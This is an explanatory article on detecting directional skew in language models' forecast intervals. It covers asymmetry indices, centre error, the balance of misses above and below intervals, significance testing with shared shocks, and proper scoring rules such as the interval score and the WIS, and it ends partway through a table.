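# Optimism and Pessimism Skew in Language Model Prediction Intervals

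## What it means for a prediction interval to lean

Language models often give a range when they forecast a number. The appendix to *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of how well such models forecast quantities, includes an example. When asked for Montréal's population in 2027, GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, gave a point forecast of about 4.76 million for the metropolitan area and a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. The lower bound is 0.24 million below the point forecast and the upper bound is 0.20 million above it, so the range extends slightly further down than up.

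A lean is a systematic upward or downward tendency that persists over many questions, so a single forecast for a year that has not yet happened cannot show one. In GPT-5.1's answer, the lower end of the interval matches a decline of the sort that Quebec's statistics institute projects, and the upper end assumes that the recent trend continues. That may be a sound reading of the city's prospects.

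### The parts of a forecast

The 4.76 million figure is a point forecast, a single number for an unknown quantity. A prediction interval is a pair of bounds meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. GPT-5.1's range is not a prediction interval in this sense, because "plausible" doesn't specify a probability. We can't tell whether such ranges should contain the true figure 90% of the time or 50% of the time.

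If it had been a 90% interval, its bounds would normally be quantiles. A quantile is the value that the outcome should fall below with a given probability, and the bounds of an equal-tailed 90% interval are the 5th and 95th percentiles. The documentation of sktime, a forecasting library, notes that an outcome is as likely to fall above such an interval as below it. For Montréal, that would mean a 5% chance of more than 4.96 million people and a 5% chance of fewer than 4.52 million. Much of the confusion about "skewed" intervals comes from assuming that these equal probabilities require the bounds to be equally far from the central forecast.

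Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. If 750 of a thousand 90% intervals contain the outcome, coverage is 75%, below the nominal 90%. None of the eleven models in QuantSightBench reached the nominal level. Two broader terms come from *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007). Calibration is the statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes, so it depends on both. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, and it depends on the forecasts alone. A range of 4.75 to 4.77 million for Montréal would be much sharper than GPT-5.1's and probably much worse calibrated.

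Coverage does not depend on which side of the interval the misses fall on. In the example, it would be 75% whether all 250 misses lay above the upper bound or were split evenly between the two sides.

### Four things that "skewed" can mean

Interval asymmetry is how much further one bound lies from the point forecast than the other. The Montréal range is slightly asymmetric, with its lower bound 0.04 million further from the point forecast than its upper bound. Anyone can compute this from the model's answer alone, so it cannot establish an error on its own.

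Centre error and miss balance both require outcomes. Centre error is the average of the point forecast minus the outcome, so it is positive when point forecasts run too high. Miss balance compares the share of outcomes above the upper bound with the share below the lower bound. The two measures can give very different results because miss balance counts every miss equally, regardless of size, whereas one very large miss can outweigh twenty small ones in centre error.

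A lean can also be a tilt toward good or bad news. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) measure this kind of tilt in the probabilities that language models give for success and for failure. They call their measure "Skew" and distinguish it in a footnote from the skewness of a distribution. It also differs from interval asymmetry, because their questions don't ask for intervals.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same forecast. Suppose Montréal turns out to have 4.60 million people in 2027. The range extended further below the point forecast than above it, which looks like a lean toward low values, but the point forecast was 0.16 million too high. Miss balance would be unaffected, since 4.60 million is inside the range. If this happened across a hundred cities, the intervals would have both a downward asymmetry and an upward centre error. These can occur together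 because a forecaster whose point forecast is too high may well set a distant lower bound if a much lower value seems possible.

Averaging over questions can also hide a lean. Gneiting and colleagues discuss a forecaster, invented by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, who assigns each question at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are half a standard deviation too high, another's are too low by the same amount, and the third's are centred correctly but too wide. Across all the questions, the share of outcomes below each stated quantile is within 0.32 percentage points of what it should be, even though none of the students forecasts well. Similarly, a model could lean high on prices and low on case counts but show no lean on a mixed set of questions.

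### Lopsided but correct, symmetric but biased

Suppose a commodity costs $100 today and the right 90% interval for next year's price runs from $50 to $200. There is a one-in-twenty chance that the price more than halves and the same chance that it more than doubles. The upper bound should be further from $100 than the lower one, here twice as far, because a price cannot fall below zero but can rise a very long way. The same is true of the number of cases in an epidemic or the time it takes to finish a railway.

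Forecasters often take logarithms of such quantities, which makes halving and doubling steps of equal size. They build a symmetric interval on the log scale and convert its ends back to dollars. *Prediction intervals*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, notes that the conversion preserves coverage even though the interval is no longer symmetric around the point forecast.

Suppose the dollar interval is instead symmetric, from $50 to $150. If the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve, the outcome will land above $150 about 17% of the time and below $50 only 5% of the time. The upper bound is too low even though the interval is symmetric, and coverage drops to about 78%.

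So for many quantities, the right benchmark is the quantity's own asymmetry rather than zero, though that asymmetry is often hard to know in advance. The floor at zero matters more when the forecast is more uncertain relative to its level. It hardly matters for Montréal's population, because no reasonable forecast for 2027 comes near zero. Any asymmetry there needs a different justification, which GPT-5.1 tried to give.

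### Which number is the point forecast?

A point forecast may be a mean, a median or a mode (the most likely value). The three are equal for symmetric, single-peaked distributions, but they differ for the commodity above, whose price has a median of $100, a mean of about $109 and a mode of about $84.

How asymmetric an interval looks depends heavily on which central value it is measured from. The upper bound of $200 is about 3.5 times as far from the most likely price as the lower bound of $50 is. It is twice as far from the median and about 1.5 times as far from the mean, although the interval and the belief behind it are the same in each case.

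Centre error has the same ambiguity. Over many such commodities the average outcome would be $109, so a forecaster who truthfully reported medians would be $9 too low on average, and one who reported most likely values would be $25 too low. Both would appear to expect low prices, even though their beliefs are perfectly accurate.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset whose median value on any day is only 0.455 of its mean. He compared three forecasters: a "statistician" who knows the process and reports the true mean each day, an "optimist" who always says 5, and a "pessimist" who always says 0.05. The pessimist had the lowest average absolute error at 0.96, compared with 0.97 for the statistician and 4.35 for the optimist. The pessimist beat the statistician because absolute error rewards forecasts of the median, and the statistician reported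 the mean. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a point forecast must either name the quantity they want or disclose the scoring rule beforehand.

The label "point forecast" in the Montréal answer does neither. Qin and Andriushchenko do better in the prompt for the benchmark itself, where they ask for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound. Statistical software can also cause confusion. *Transformations and adjustments*, from the same textbook, points out that when a program forecasts on a transformed scale and converts the result back, it usually returns the median. A user who mistakes that median for the mean will think the interval leans when it does not.

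### Up is not the same as optimistic

Suppose a model forecasts that 5% of a country's labour force will be unemployed next year, with an interval from 4% to 7%. The interval extends two points above the forecast and one point below it. If the model is consistent, its forecast for the share of the labour force in work must be 95%, with an interval from 93% to 96%, which extends one point above the forecast and two points below it. Both intervals express the same belief and lean toward bad news, but the first leans up and the second leans down because the variable is different.

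A question's valence is whether a higher value would be good or bad news. An upward lean is optimistic only when higher is better, so someone has to decide the valence of each question before calling a lean optimistic. An average over questions about unemployment, profits, deaths and wages could show no upward or downward lean even if every forecast was too optimistic, because low forecasts of unemployment and deaths could offset high forecasts of profits and wages. Some quantities have no clear valence. A larger population in Montréal is good news for a landlord and perhaps bad news for a tenant, so it isn't clear that a forecast of 4.76 million could be optimistic in any useful sense.

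### Leans in human forecasts

Psychologists studied whether people's predictions lean toward good or bad outcomes long before language models existed. In Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), 258 college students estimated how their own chances of experiencing 42 events differed from those of their classmates. Overall, they rated their chances above average for good events and below average for bad ones, which cannot be true of the whole class. The students compared their chances with others' rather than giving intervals for a quantity. People can also be pessimistic about rare good events and common bad ones, because they tend to think common events are likelier to happen to them than to others and rare events less likely.

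The best-known evidence on human prediction intervals comes from *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013), which surveyed US financial executives every quarter from 2001 to 2011 and collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the coming year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Executives gave an expected return, a low value they thought the return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high value they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The low and high values form an 80% interval, but the actual return fell within it 36% of the time.

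Most of that failure comes from intervals that were too narrow. The average interval spanned 14.5 percentage points, while the middle 80% of actual one-year returns since 1950 spanned 42.2. The intervals also leaned downward. The average expected return was 5.8%, with bounds at −2.7% and 11.8%, so the interval reached 8.5 points below the expected return but only 6.0 points above it. Some of this asymmetry is justified, since historical returns also reach slightly further below their mean than above it (21.8 points against 20.4), but the executives' asymmetry was much stronger.

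Their centre error, meanwhile, pointed up, and their misses hardly pointed anywhere:

| Survey quarters | Average forecast minus outcome (points) | Outcome below interval | Outcome inside | Outcome above interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2001–2011 | +3.1 | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| Calm period, June 2003 to November 2006 | −2.8 | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| Expected market volatility above its median | +5.2 | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |
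| Expected market volatility below its median | +0.8 | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% |

In quarters of low expected volatility, the point forecasts were slightly too high on average, yet outcomes landed above the interval more often than below it. Crashes probably explain the mismatch. A crash shifts the average error a lot, but in the miss balance it counts the same as an outcome just outside the interval. The upper bounds were set too close to the point forecasts, so ordinary good years easily exceeded them.

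Judged on the calm period alone, these executives would look pessimistic. Their forecasts were 2.8 points too low, and outcomes exceeded the upper bound almost seven times as often as they fell below the lower one. Everyone who answers in a given quarter is trying to predict the same return, so the 13,300 forecasts cover only 40 outcomes, and these overlap. Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error on their coverage figure at 7.8 points, so the gap between 30.5% and 33.2% looks like noise.

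A longer run of the same survey supports this. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, added the surveys up to 2017 and found that the average forecast and the average return were both 5.0%, so the centre error had vanished. Coverage had not improved, and in the newer surveys it was only 24%. The downward asymmetry was also present, with the midpoint of the interval about 1.5 points below the point forecast on average.

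In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o nearly the same three questions, this time about individual stocks, and gave it each stock's past monthly returns. The model's expected return averaged 2.2% a month, about twice the 1.15% that the stocks later earned. But both of its bounds were below the corresponding percentiles of the returns it had been given.

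## How to measure the direction of an interval

GPT-4o's stock forecasts were too high in the middle and too low at both ends, so no single number can describe their direction. An evaluator can measure the interval's asymmetry first, before any outcomes are known, and then centre error. Miss balance comes last because it requires enough outcomes for a reasonable number to fall outside the intervals.

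### Asymmetry

Call the lower bound L, the median M and the upper bound U. The asymmetry index is

(U + L − 2M) / (U − L)

An interval's direction can be measured as the distance from the median to the upper bound, minus the distance from the median to the lower bound, divided by the interval's width. The result is zero when the median is in the middle, +1 when it is on the lower bound, and −1 when it is on the upper bound. A result outside that range means the model put its median outside the interval, and it's better to count such answers separately than to include them in the average.

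The formula is an old measure of skewness in data. According to a 2017 blog post by SAS, a statistical software company, the original version uses quartiles, Kelly's version uses the 10th and 90th percentiles, and Hinkley allowed any symmetric pair of percentiles in 1975. For a 90% interval, the pair is the 5th and 95th percentiles.

A correct interval can have a nonzero index. If a quantity is lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), with a median of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, its 5th and 95th percentiles are about 44 and 228. A forecaster who knows this distribution and reports it exactly gets an index of about +0.39, because the interval reaches 128 above the median and only 56 below it.

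The same index on logarithms is

(ln U + ln L − 2 ln M) / (ln U − ln L)

and for this forecast it is 0. A correct forecast can therefore look strongly lopsided or perfectly balanced, depending on the scale.

The raw index also grows with uncertainty. A correct 90% interval would score +0.08 if the log standard deviation were 0.1 and +0.68 if it were 1.0. The index grows with the confidence level too. In the original example, a correct 50% interval scores +0.17 and a correct 80% interval +0.31. So a model's raw index may be higher for epidemics than for populations only because epidemics are harder to forecast.

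Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, and investment returns can be negative, so the usual fix is to take the logarithm of one plus the return. The average bounds in the executives' survey give a raw index of −0.17, compared with −0.03 for the historical spread of returns. On the log scale the executives' index is −0.21, so the choice of scale does not explain their downward asymmetry.

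*Skew-adaptive conformal prediction* (Marques and Graziadei, 2026) presents a method for building lopsided intervals and measures asymmetry as half the logarithm of the ratio of the upper distance to the lower distance. The lognormal example scores 0.41 on this measure. It ranks intervals in the same order as the index above but is unbounded, so extremely lopsided intervals have more influence on an average.

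Whichever version an evaluator picks, M has to come from the model. Qin and Andriushchenko use the midpoint of each interval as the point estimate when they compare errors with widths. That is harmless for their purpose, but the asymmetry index of an interval around its own midpoint is always zero. Using the midpoint would also distort centre error. The midpoint of the correct lognormal interval is 136, so a perfect forecaster would seem to expect values 36% above the true median.

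### When the point forecast is not the median

A headline forecast may also differ from the median that the same forecaster would give. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) tested this on a long-running survey of economists, who predict GDP growth and inflation as single numbers and also assign probabilities to ranges of values. The paper compared each point prediction with the mean, median and mode of the same person's distribution. Most point predictions were quite close to these central values, but those that deviated tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than the distribution did.

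An evaluator can detect this lean without any outcomes, but it can look like asymmetry in the interval. Suppose an economist's distribution for growth has a median of 2% and a symmetric 90% interval from 0% to 4%, but the economist announces 2.4%. Measured from the announced figure, the index is −0.2. The interval appears to stretch toward bad news only because the point forecast is optimistic. The executives' −0.17 could have the same cause, but their survey collected only one central number, so an evaluator cannot check.

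A favourable point forecast doesn't prove a favourable belief. Gneiting quotes three economists who explain that surveys ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best". Some respondents may report means and others medians or modes, and people for whom errors in one direction are worse may report some other quantile.

The equivalent test for a language model is to ask it for a headline forecast and a median, subtract one from the other, and divide the difference by the interval's width. The sign must then be reversed for questions where a higher value is bad news. Cho and Koshiyama's method, which uses paired probability questions, also needs no outcomes.

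### Centre error across units

QuantSightBench includes questions about the 2025 silver deficit (117.6 million ounces), a climate finance commitment (an answer of 300) and deaths in an Air India crash (260). Averaging the raw errors on such questions would be meaningless because the questions with the largest numbers would dominate the average.

Converting errors to percentages can itself create a lean. Suppose a forecaster always gives the true median of 100 in the lognormal example. The average error is +13% if the evaluator divides each error by the outcome, and −13% if the evaluator divides by the forecast. The average of the log errors, ln M − ln Y for outcome Y, is zero. The log error is therefore the safer default for positive quantities that vary by large factors. An average log error of 0.10 means that forecasts typically exceed outcomes by a factor of about 1.1.

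Where logs don't work, signed errors can be divided by an estimate of how large errors usually are for that kind of case, as Marques and Graziadei do. This keeps the direction and removes the units. The typical past change in each series is a better divisor than the width of the model's own interval, because it is the same for every model. Dividing by interval width makes a model with narrow intervals appear to lean more than one with wide intervals, even when their point forecasts are identical.

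### Which side the misses fall on

Too many outcomes above the upper bounds mean that those bounds are too low, and too many below the lower bounds mean that those are too high. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) therefore recommend checking the 5% and 95% quantiles separately in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*. About 95% of outcomes should exceed the 5% quantile, and about 5% should exceed the 95% quantile.

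Outcomes outside the interval should split evenly above and below only if the interval is equal-tailed, and a model asked for "a 90% interval" may give a different kind. The shortest interval that contains 90% of the lognormal distribution runs from about 31 to 195, with 9% of outcomes above it and 1% below. An evaluator who expected 5% on each side would conclude that the model leans low, even if it had correctly given the shortest 90% interval.

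Counts can also produce a false sign of skew. If there is a 30% chance of no cases, the correct 5th percentile is zero. No outcome can fall below zero, so every miss must be an upper miss. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026), like similar theoretical work, handles such ties by randomization. It would give an outcome of zero a random position between 0 and 0.30 in the forecast distribution. This requires the forecast probability of zero, which the two bounds don't provide. With only the bounds, the simplest remedy is to exclude questions whose lower bound is the lowest possible value.

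The position of an outcome is useful for ordinary quantities too. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome, formally called the probability integral transform. In the lognormal example, an outcome of 44 has position 0.05 and an outcome of 100 has position 0.5. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, trace the idea to Dawid in 1984 and the practice of plotting the positions as a histogram to Diebold and colleagues in 1998. If the forecasts are calibrated, the histogram should be flat.

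When forecasts run too high, most outcomes fall at low positions and the histogram slopes down from left to right. When forecasts run too low, it slopes up. Intervals that are too narrow produce a U shape, with outcomes concentrated at both ends, and intervals that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. Bosse and colleagues also compute a bias score, 1 minus twice the position, which ranges from −1 when all of the forecast's probability is below the outcome to +1 when all of it is above.

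A model that supplies only a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile gives a histogram with four bins, which should hold 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the outcomes. This histogram is coarse, but *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, advises using few bins for small test sets.

### Telling a narrow interval from a shifted one

One-sided misses suggest that an interval's centre is shifted, but an interval that is too narrow can also produce them. The outcomes in every row of this table come from the same lognormal distribution, which has a median of 100.

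| Forecast | Median | Interval | Outcomes below | Outcomes above | Outcomes above the stated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 44 to 228 | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Everything 30% too high | 130 | 57 to 296 | 13% | 1.5% | 30% |
| Narrow, centre correct | 100 | 72 to 164 | 26% | 16% | 50% |
| Narrow, centre too high | 109 | 72 to 164 | 26% | 16% | 43% |

The third forecaster took the correct interval and halved the distance from the median to each bound. The median is right and the raw asymmetry index is still +0.39, but the misses fall mainly below the interval, as they would if the forecasts were too high. Lognormal outcomes are denser below the median than above it, so halving both distances leaves more of them outside the interval on the lower side. The fourth forecaster has the same bounds, and therefore the same misses, but its median is too high.

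Only the last column shows whether a forecaster's intervals are off-centre or just too narrow. A shifted centre puts more than half of the outcomes on one side of the median, whereas narrowness alone leaves half on each side. Reliably distinguishing the fourth forecaster's 43% from an even split would take a little over 400 questions. If a model gives bounds but no median, the two explanations cannot be told apart.

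A full forecast distribution allows a more sensitive comparison. *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting* (2017) checks for bias by comparing the average position of outcomes within the forecast distribution with 1/2, and for wrong width by comparing the variance of those positions with 1/12 (about 0.083). A flat histogram has these values. If forecasts are all 30% too high, the average position is about 0.36. If they have the right centre but half the right spread on the log scale, the average stays at 0.5 and the variance rises to about 0.15.

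Neither check works well when opposite leans are mixed, as with Hamill's three students. If a model's forecasts are too high by a factor of 1.3 on half the questions and too low by the same factor on the other half, about 7% of all outcomes fall beyond each end of the interval, which looks like mild overconfidence. In *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), Hamill warns that a U shape is easy to misread. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) raises the same concern about pooled coverage, because overconfidence in one region can offset underconfidence in another.

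Results can be split by topic or by how far ahead the forecast looks, but should not be split by the outcome itself. Qin and Andriushchenko report coverage by the size of the true answer, which is a natural way to look for problems of scale. That grouping would be misleading for the balance between upper and lower misses, because the group with the largest answers will contain more than its share of surprisingly large ones, and even a perfect forecaster would show extra upper misses there. Grouping by the size of the median forecast avoids this.

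### How many misses are enough

Suppose a model gives 90% intervals for 200 questions. About 10 outcomes should fall above their intervals and about 10 below. If 16 fall above and 4 below, coverage is still exactly 90%. A sign test assumes that each miss is equally likely to be above or below. Under that assumption, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4, in either direction, has a probability of 0.012.

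Each bound can also be tested separately. *Forecasting With Factor-Augmented Quantile Autoregressions* (2020) points out that Christoffersen's standard test of coverage applies to a single quantile, since a quantile is a one-sided interval. Here, the separate tests give weaker evidence than the comparison between the two sides. If the upper bounds were correct, 16 or more outcomes would exceed them 4.4% of the time, and if the lower bounds were correct, 4 or fewer would fall below them 2.6% of the time.

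A lean of 4 to 1 is large, though, and 200 questions are barely enough to detect it. The table shows roughly how many questions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a lean with a sign test at the 5% level.

| True split of misses | Misses needed | Questions needed at 90% coverage | Questions needed at 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 20 | 20 | 200 | 80 |
| 67 to 33 | 70 | 700 | 280 |
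| 60 to 40 | 195 | 1,950 | 780 |

Overconfident models are easier to test because they miss more often. At the 75.3% coverage that GPT-5.4 achieved on QuantSightBench, its 1,000 questions would yield about 247 misses, enough to detect a 60 to 40 split if the questions were independent. Testing the centre with the median takes fewer questions, because every question contributes. For the forecaster in the earlier table whose numbers are all 30% too high, detecting the bias would take roughly 50 questions with the median and 80 with the misses.

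### Shared shocks

These calculations assume that misses are independent, but often they aren't. A war that raises the oil price can push fuel, freight and food prices above their upper bounds together. Suppose 12 of the 16 upper misses were on questions about energy prices after one such shock. The evidence is then closer to five independent upper misses and four lower ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for standard errors when questions come in related groups. It takes the usual variance and adds the product of the deviations for each pair of questions in the same group. Here, each outcome scores +1 if it is above the interval, −1 if it is below and 0 if it is inside, and the average score is 0.06. If all 200 questions are treated as independent, the standard error is 0.022, so the lean seems unlikely to be due to chance. If the energy questions are treated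 as one group, the standard error is 0.058, about as large as the lean. Miller found a similar increase in real data from a reading test with several questions per passage, where grouping made the standard error about three times as large.

Another method is to resample whole events rather than single questions. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, implements this by drawing events at random with replacement, recalculating the miss balance, and repeating the process many times. In the example, more than a third of the draws would omit the oil shock, and in those the misses would be about even.

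Both methods require the evaluator to decide which questions share an event, and some events affect nearly every question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2024 US presidential election as examples. It recommends several test periods, each with a different forecast date, so that any one event can affect only one period. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of calibration in most applied settings, because forecasts made at the same time tend to share errors. Hamill would allow a test if the cases are far enough apart in time and space to count as independent. For questions that all resolve within a few months, it seems right to treat a sign test's p-value as a lower bound on the true p-value.

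Asking each of 200 questions ten times still gives only 200 outcomes, so Miller advises averaging the answers to each question before calculating the standard error. Testing many topics can also produce false findings. If an evaluator tests 20 topics and none has a lean, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one will produce a p-value of 0.012 or lower. Chandrahas's library includes Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of 20 p-values to be below 0.0025 to count as significant.

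Showing that one model leans more than another is easier than showing that a single model leans. An evaluator can score both models on the same outcomes and subtract one model's score from the other's on each question, as Miller recommends for comparisons in general. If an oil shock pushes an outcome above both models' upper bounds, that question adds nothing to the difference.

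## How scoring rules treat a lopsided interval

Counting the misses on each side shows whether a model's intervals tend to be too high or too low, but it doesn't measure how wide the intervals are or how far outside them the outcomes fall. Benchmarks that rank models usually combine width and misses in a single score. Each such score treats a particular kind of interval as correct, so a forecaster who has a different kind in mind can look biased.

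### Proper scores and the pinball loss

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast and its outcome. It is proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report makes the expected score worse. Gneiting and Raftery set out the theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a 2005 technical report that became an influential journal article in 2007. They treat scores as rewards, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most later work treats them as penalties, so lower is better.

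A scoring rule can look sensible and still be improper. Gneiting and Raftery discuss one that adds the variance of the forecast to the squared error of its mean. This seems to penalize both vagueness and inaccuracy, but a forecaster scores best by claiming to have no uncertainty, because that removes the variance term and leaves the error unchanged.

The pinball loss is a proper score for a single quantile. If τ is the level of the quantile, q the forecast and y the outcome, the loss is

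τ × (y − q) when y is above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) when y is below q

For a 95th percentile, an outcome 10 units above the forecast costs 9.5, and an outcome 10 units below it costs 0.5. To see why these unequal costs lead to the right quantile, suppose a forecaster raises q by a very small amount. Write F(q) for the probability that the outcome is below q. With that probability, the loss grows at a rate of 1 − τ. Otherwise it shrinks at a rate of τ. The expected rate of change is

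(1 − τ) × F(q) − τ × (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

Raising q lowers the expected loss while F(q) is less than τ and increases it once F(q) is greater than τ. The expected loss is therefore lowest where F(q) equals τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile.

The argument holds only if y is a real outcome. In *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on examples that each had several observed values, such as prices for an Airbnb listing. They show that if the loss compares the model's 95th percentile with one calculated from those few values, the model learns the 95th percentile of a noisy estimate, which is too high. The same mistake makes low quantiles too low.

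### The interval score

An evaluator can score a 90% interval by adding the pinball loss of its lower bound L at level 0.05 to that of its upper bound U at level 0.95. If the outcome y is inside the interval, the two losses are 0.05 × (y − L) and 0.05 × (U − y), which add up to 0.05 × (U − L) wherever in the interval y falls. If y is outside, the sum is 0.05 × (U − L) plus the distance from y to the nearer bound.

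Multiplying the sum by 20 gives the interval score. In general, for an interval with nominal coverage 1 − α, the multiplier is 2/α and the score is

(U − L) + (2/α) × (L − y) if y is below L

(U − L) if y is inside the interval

(U − L) + (2/α) × (y − U) if y is above U

The interval score, which many people call the Winkler score, is the interval's width plus 2/α times the distance of any miss. Gneiting and Raftery trace it to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972.

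The interval score can distinguish between forecasts when coverage and width cannot. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose volatility depends on its current value and compared three ways of setting 95% intervals. All three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The narrowest intervals had an average width of 3.79 and an average penalty of 10.64. Intervals based on the true percentiles at each moment were slightly wider, averaging 4.00, but their average penalty was only 9.55. The narrow method achieved its lower average width by shrinking its intervals to a point when the series was most volatile.

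### A worked example

The lognormal quantity from before has a median of 100 and a correct equal-tailed 90% interval from 44 to 228, which is 184 wide. Outcomes exceed 228 in 5% of cases, by 58 on average, so the expected penalty for high outcomes is 20 × 0.05 × 58, or 58. Outcomes fall below 44 equally often, but only by 7.7 on average, which adds about 8 and brings the expected score, including the width, to 250.

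A forecaster could instead centre an interval of the same width on the median, from 8 to 192. Almost nothing falls below 8, so the penalty for low outcomes disappears. But 9.6% of outcomes land above 192, by 56 on average, and the expected penalty for those is 109. The expected score rises to 292.

| Interval | Coverage | Width | Penalty for low outcomes | Penalty for high outcomes | Expected score |
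|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed, 44 to 228 | 90.0% | 184 | 8 | 58 | 250 |
| Symmetric, 8 to 192 | 90.4% | 184 | 0 | 109 | 292 |
| Shortest, 31 to 195 | 90.0% | 164 | 1 | 102 | 267 |

(The columns are rounded separately.)

The symmetric interval scores worse than the equal-tailed one because its penalty for high outcomes is 50 points higher, while its penalty for low outcomes is only 8 points lower. An evaluator who looked only at coverage and width would slightly prefer the symmetric interval, because it is equally wide and its coverage is 0.4 percentage points higher.

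### Why an honest shortest interval seems to lean

The count of misses already made the shortest 90% interval, from 31 to 195, seem to lean low, even though it is correct. Its expected interval score is also 17 points worse than that of the equal-tailed interval, although it is 20 units narrower. Its log asymmetry index is −0.27 rather than 0, which also suggests a low lean.

The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses for the 5th and 95th percentiles, so reporting those percentiles gives the best expected score. A score with a fixed penalty for each miss, whatever its distance, can favor the shortest 90% interval instead, but only if the penalty suits the quantity's scale. With a penalty of 600, the best interval for the lognormal quantity is the shortest 90% interval. For a quantity with a median of 200 and the same log standard deviation, the same penalty makes a 79% interval best,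 because covering the same probability takes a wider interval while the penalty stays the same.

Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) proved in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that, for many realistic classes of distributions, no score can always reward the shortest interval that holds a given probability. One example, which they take from earlier work, shows why. Suppose distribution A spreads 90% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1, and distribution B spreads 90% evenly between 0 and 2. Both spread the remaining 10% evenly between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1 for A and 0 to 2 for B. If a forecaster's belief is mostly A with a tiny share of B, slightly less than 90% of the probability lies between 0 and 1, so the shortest interval jumps to 0 to 2. Expected scores change smoothly with the share of B, so a score that clearly favours 0 to 1 under A will still favour it when that share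 is tiny, even though the correct interval is now 0 to 2.

Their proof leaves open whether a suitable score exists for some smooth distributions, such as mixtures of bell curves. They recommend equal-tailed intervals, and they show that the interval score is essentially the only proper choice for these if the score must treat both sides alike and not depend on where zero is on the scale. A benchmark that uses the interval score therefore rewards reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles, even if its prompt specifies only an interval.

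Small counts are an exception, because several intervals can be equally correct. In another of Brehmer and Gneiting's examples, the outcome is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. For an 80% interval, the ranges 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 all have an expected score of 3. A forecaster could therefore always choose 0 to 2, and have every miss fall above the interval, or always choose 1 to 3, and have every miss fall below it, without worsening the expected score.

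### From one interval to a whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the same idea to a complete forecast distribution. It takes the pinball loss at every level from 0 to 1, averages the losses and doubles the result. An equivalent definition is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where F(x) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than x, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least as large as the outcome and 0 otherwise. The CRPS has the same units as the quantity itself. If the forecast is a single number with no uncertainty, it equals the absolute error.

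The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) integrates squared errors over every yes-or-no question of the form "will the outcome be at most x?" A benchmark with only a few of these questions can rank models in the opposite order from the CRPS.

Most forecasters give a handful of quantiles rather than a full distribution. For these, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the weighted interval score, or WIS. With a median M and K intervals at different confidence levels, it is

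WIS = [½ × |y − M| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

where ISₖ is the interval score of interval k. This equals twice the average pinball loss over all the quantiles. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected pandemic forecasts from many teams, asked for a median and 11 intervals, or 23 quantiles. With that many, the WIS is very close to the CRPS.

Both scores reward forecasts for being near the outcome, even when they gave it very little probability. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, one with a mean of 60 and a narrower one with a mean of 80, when the outcome is 190. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, so it ranks the lower forecast first, because that forecast's wider spread gave 190 more probability. The WIS ranks the higher forecast first, with a penalty of 88.9 against 105.3 for the lower one, according to figures Bracher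 and colleagues corrected in 2022. If the count is hospital beds, the WIS ranking seems more useful, since the higher forecast's 95th percentile was 128 beds and the lower one's was only 118.

### Splitting the score by direction

A total score does not show which way a forecast leans. Suppose one forecaster multiplies every number in the correct lognormal forecast by 1.3, and another divides every number by 1.3. The first forecast is too high and the second too low, but their expected interval scores are almost identical, at 288 and 289.

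The WIS can reveal the difference because it is a sum of three parts. Spread comes from the widths of the intervals. Overprediction is the penalty for outcomes below the lower bounds, where the forecast was too high, and underprediction is the penalty for outcomes above the upper bounds. The median works like an interval of zero width, so its error counts as overprediction when the outcome is below it and underprediction when above. This table gives the expected value of each part for a forecast with a median and one 90% interval.

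| Forecast | Interval score | WIS | Spread | Overprediction | Underprediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 250 | 22.8 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
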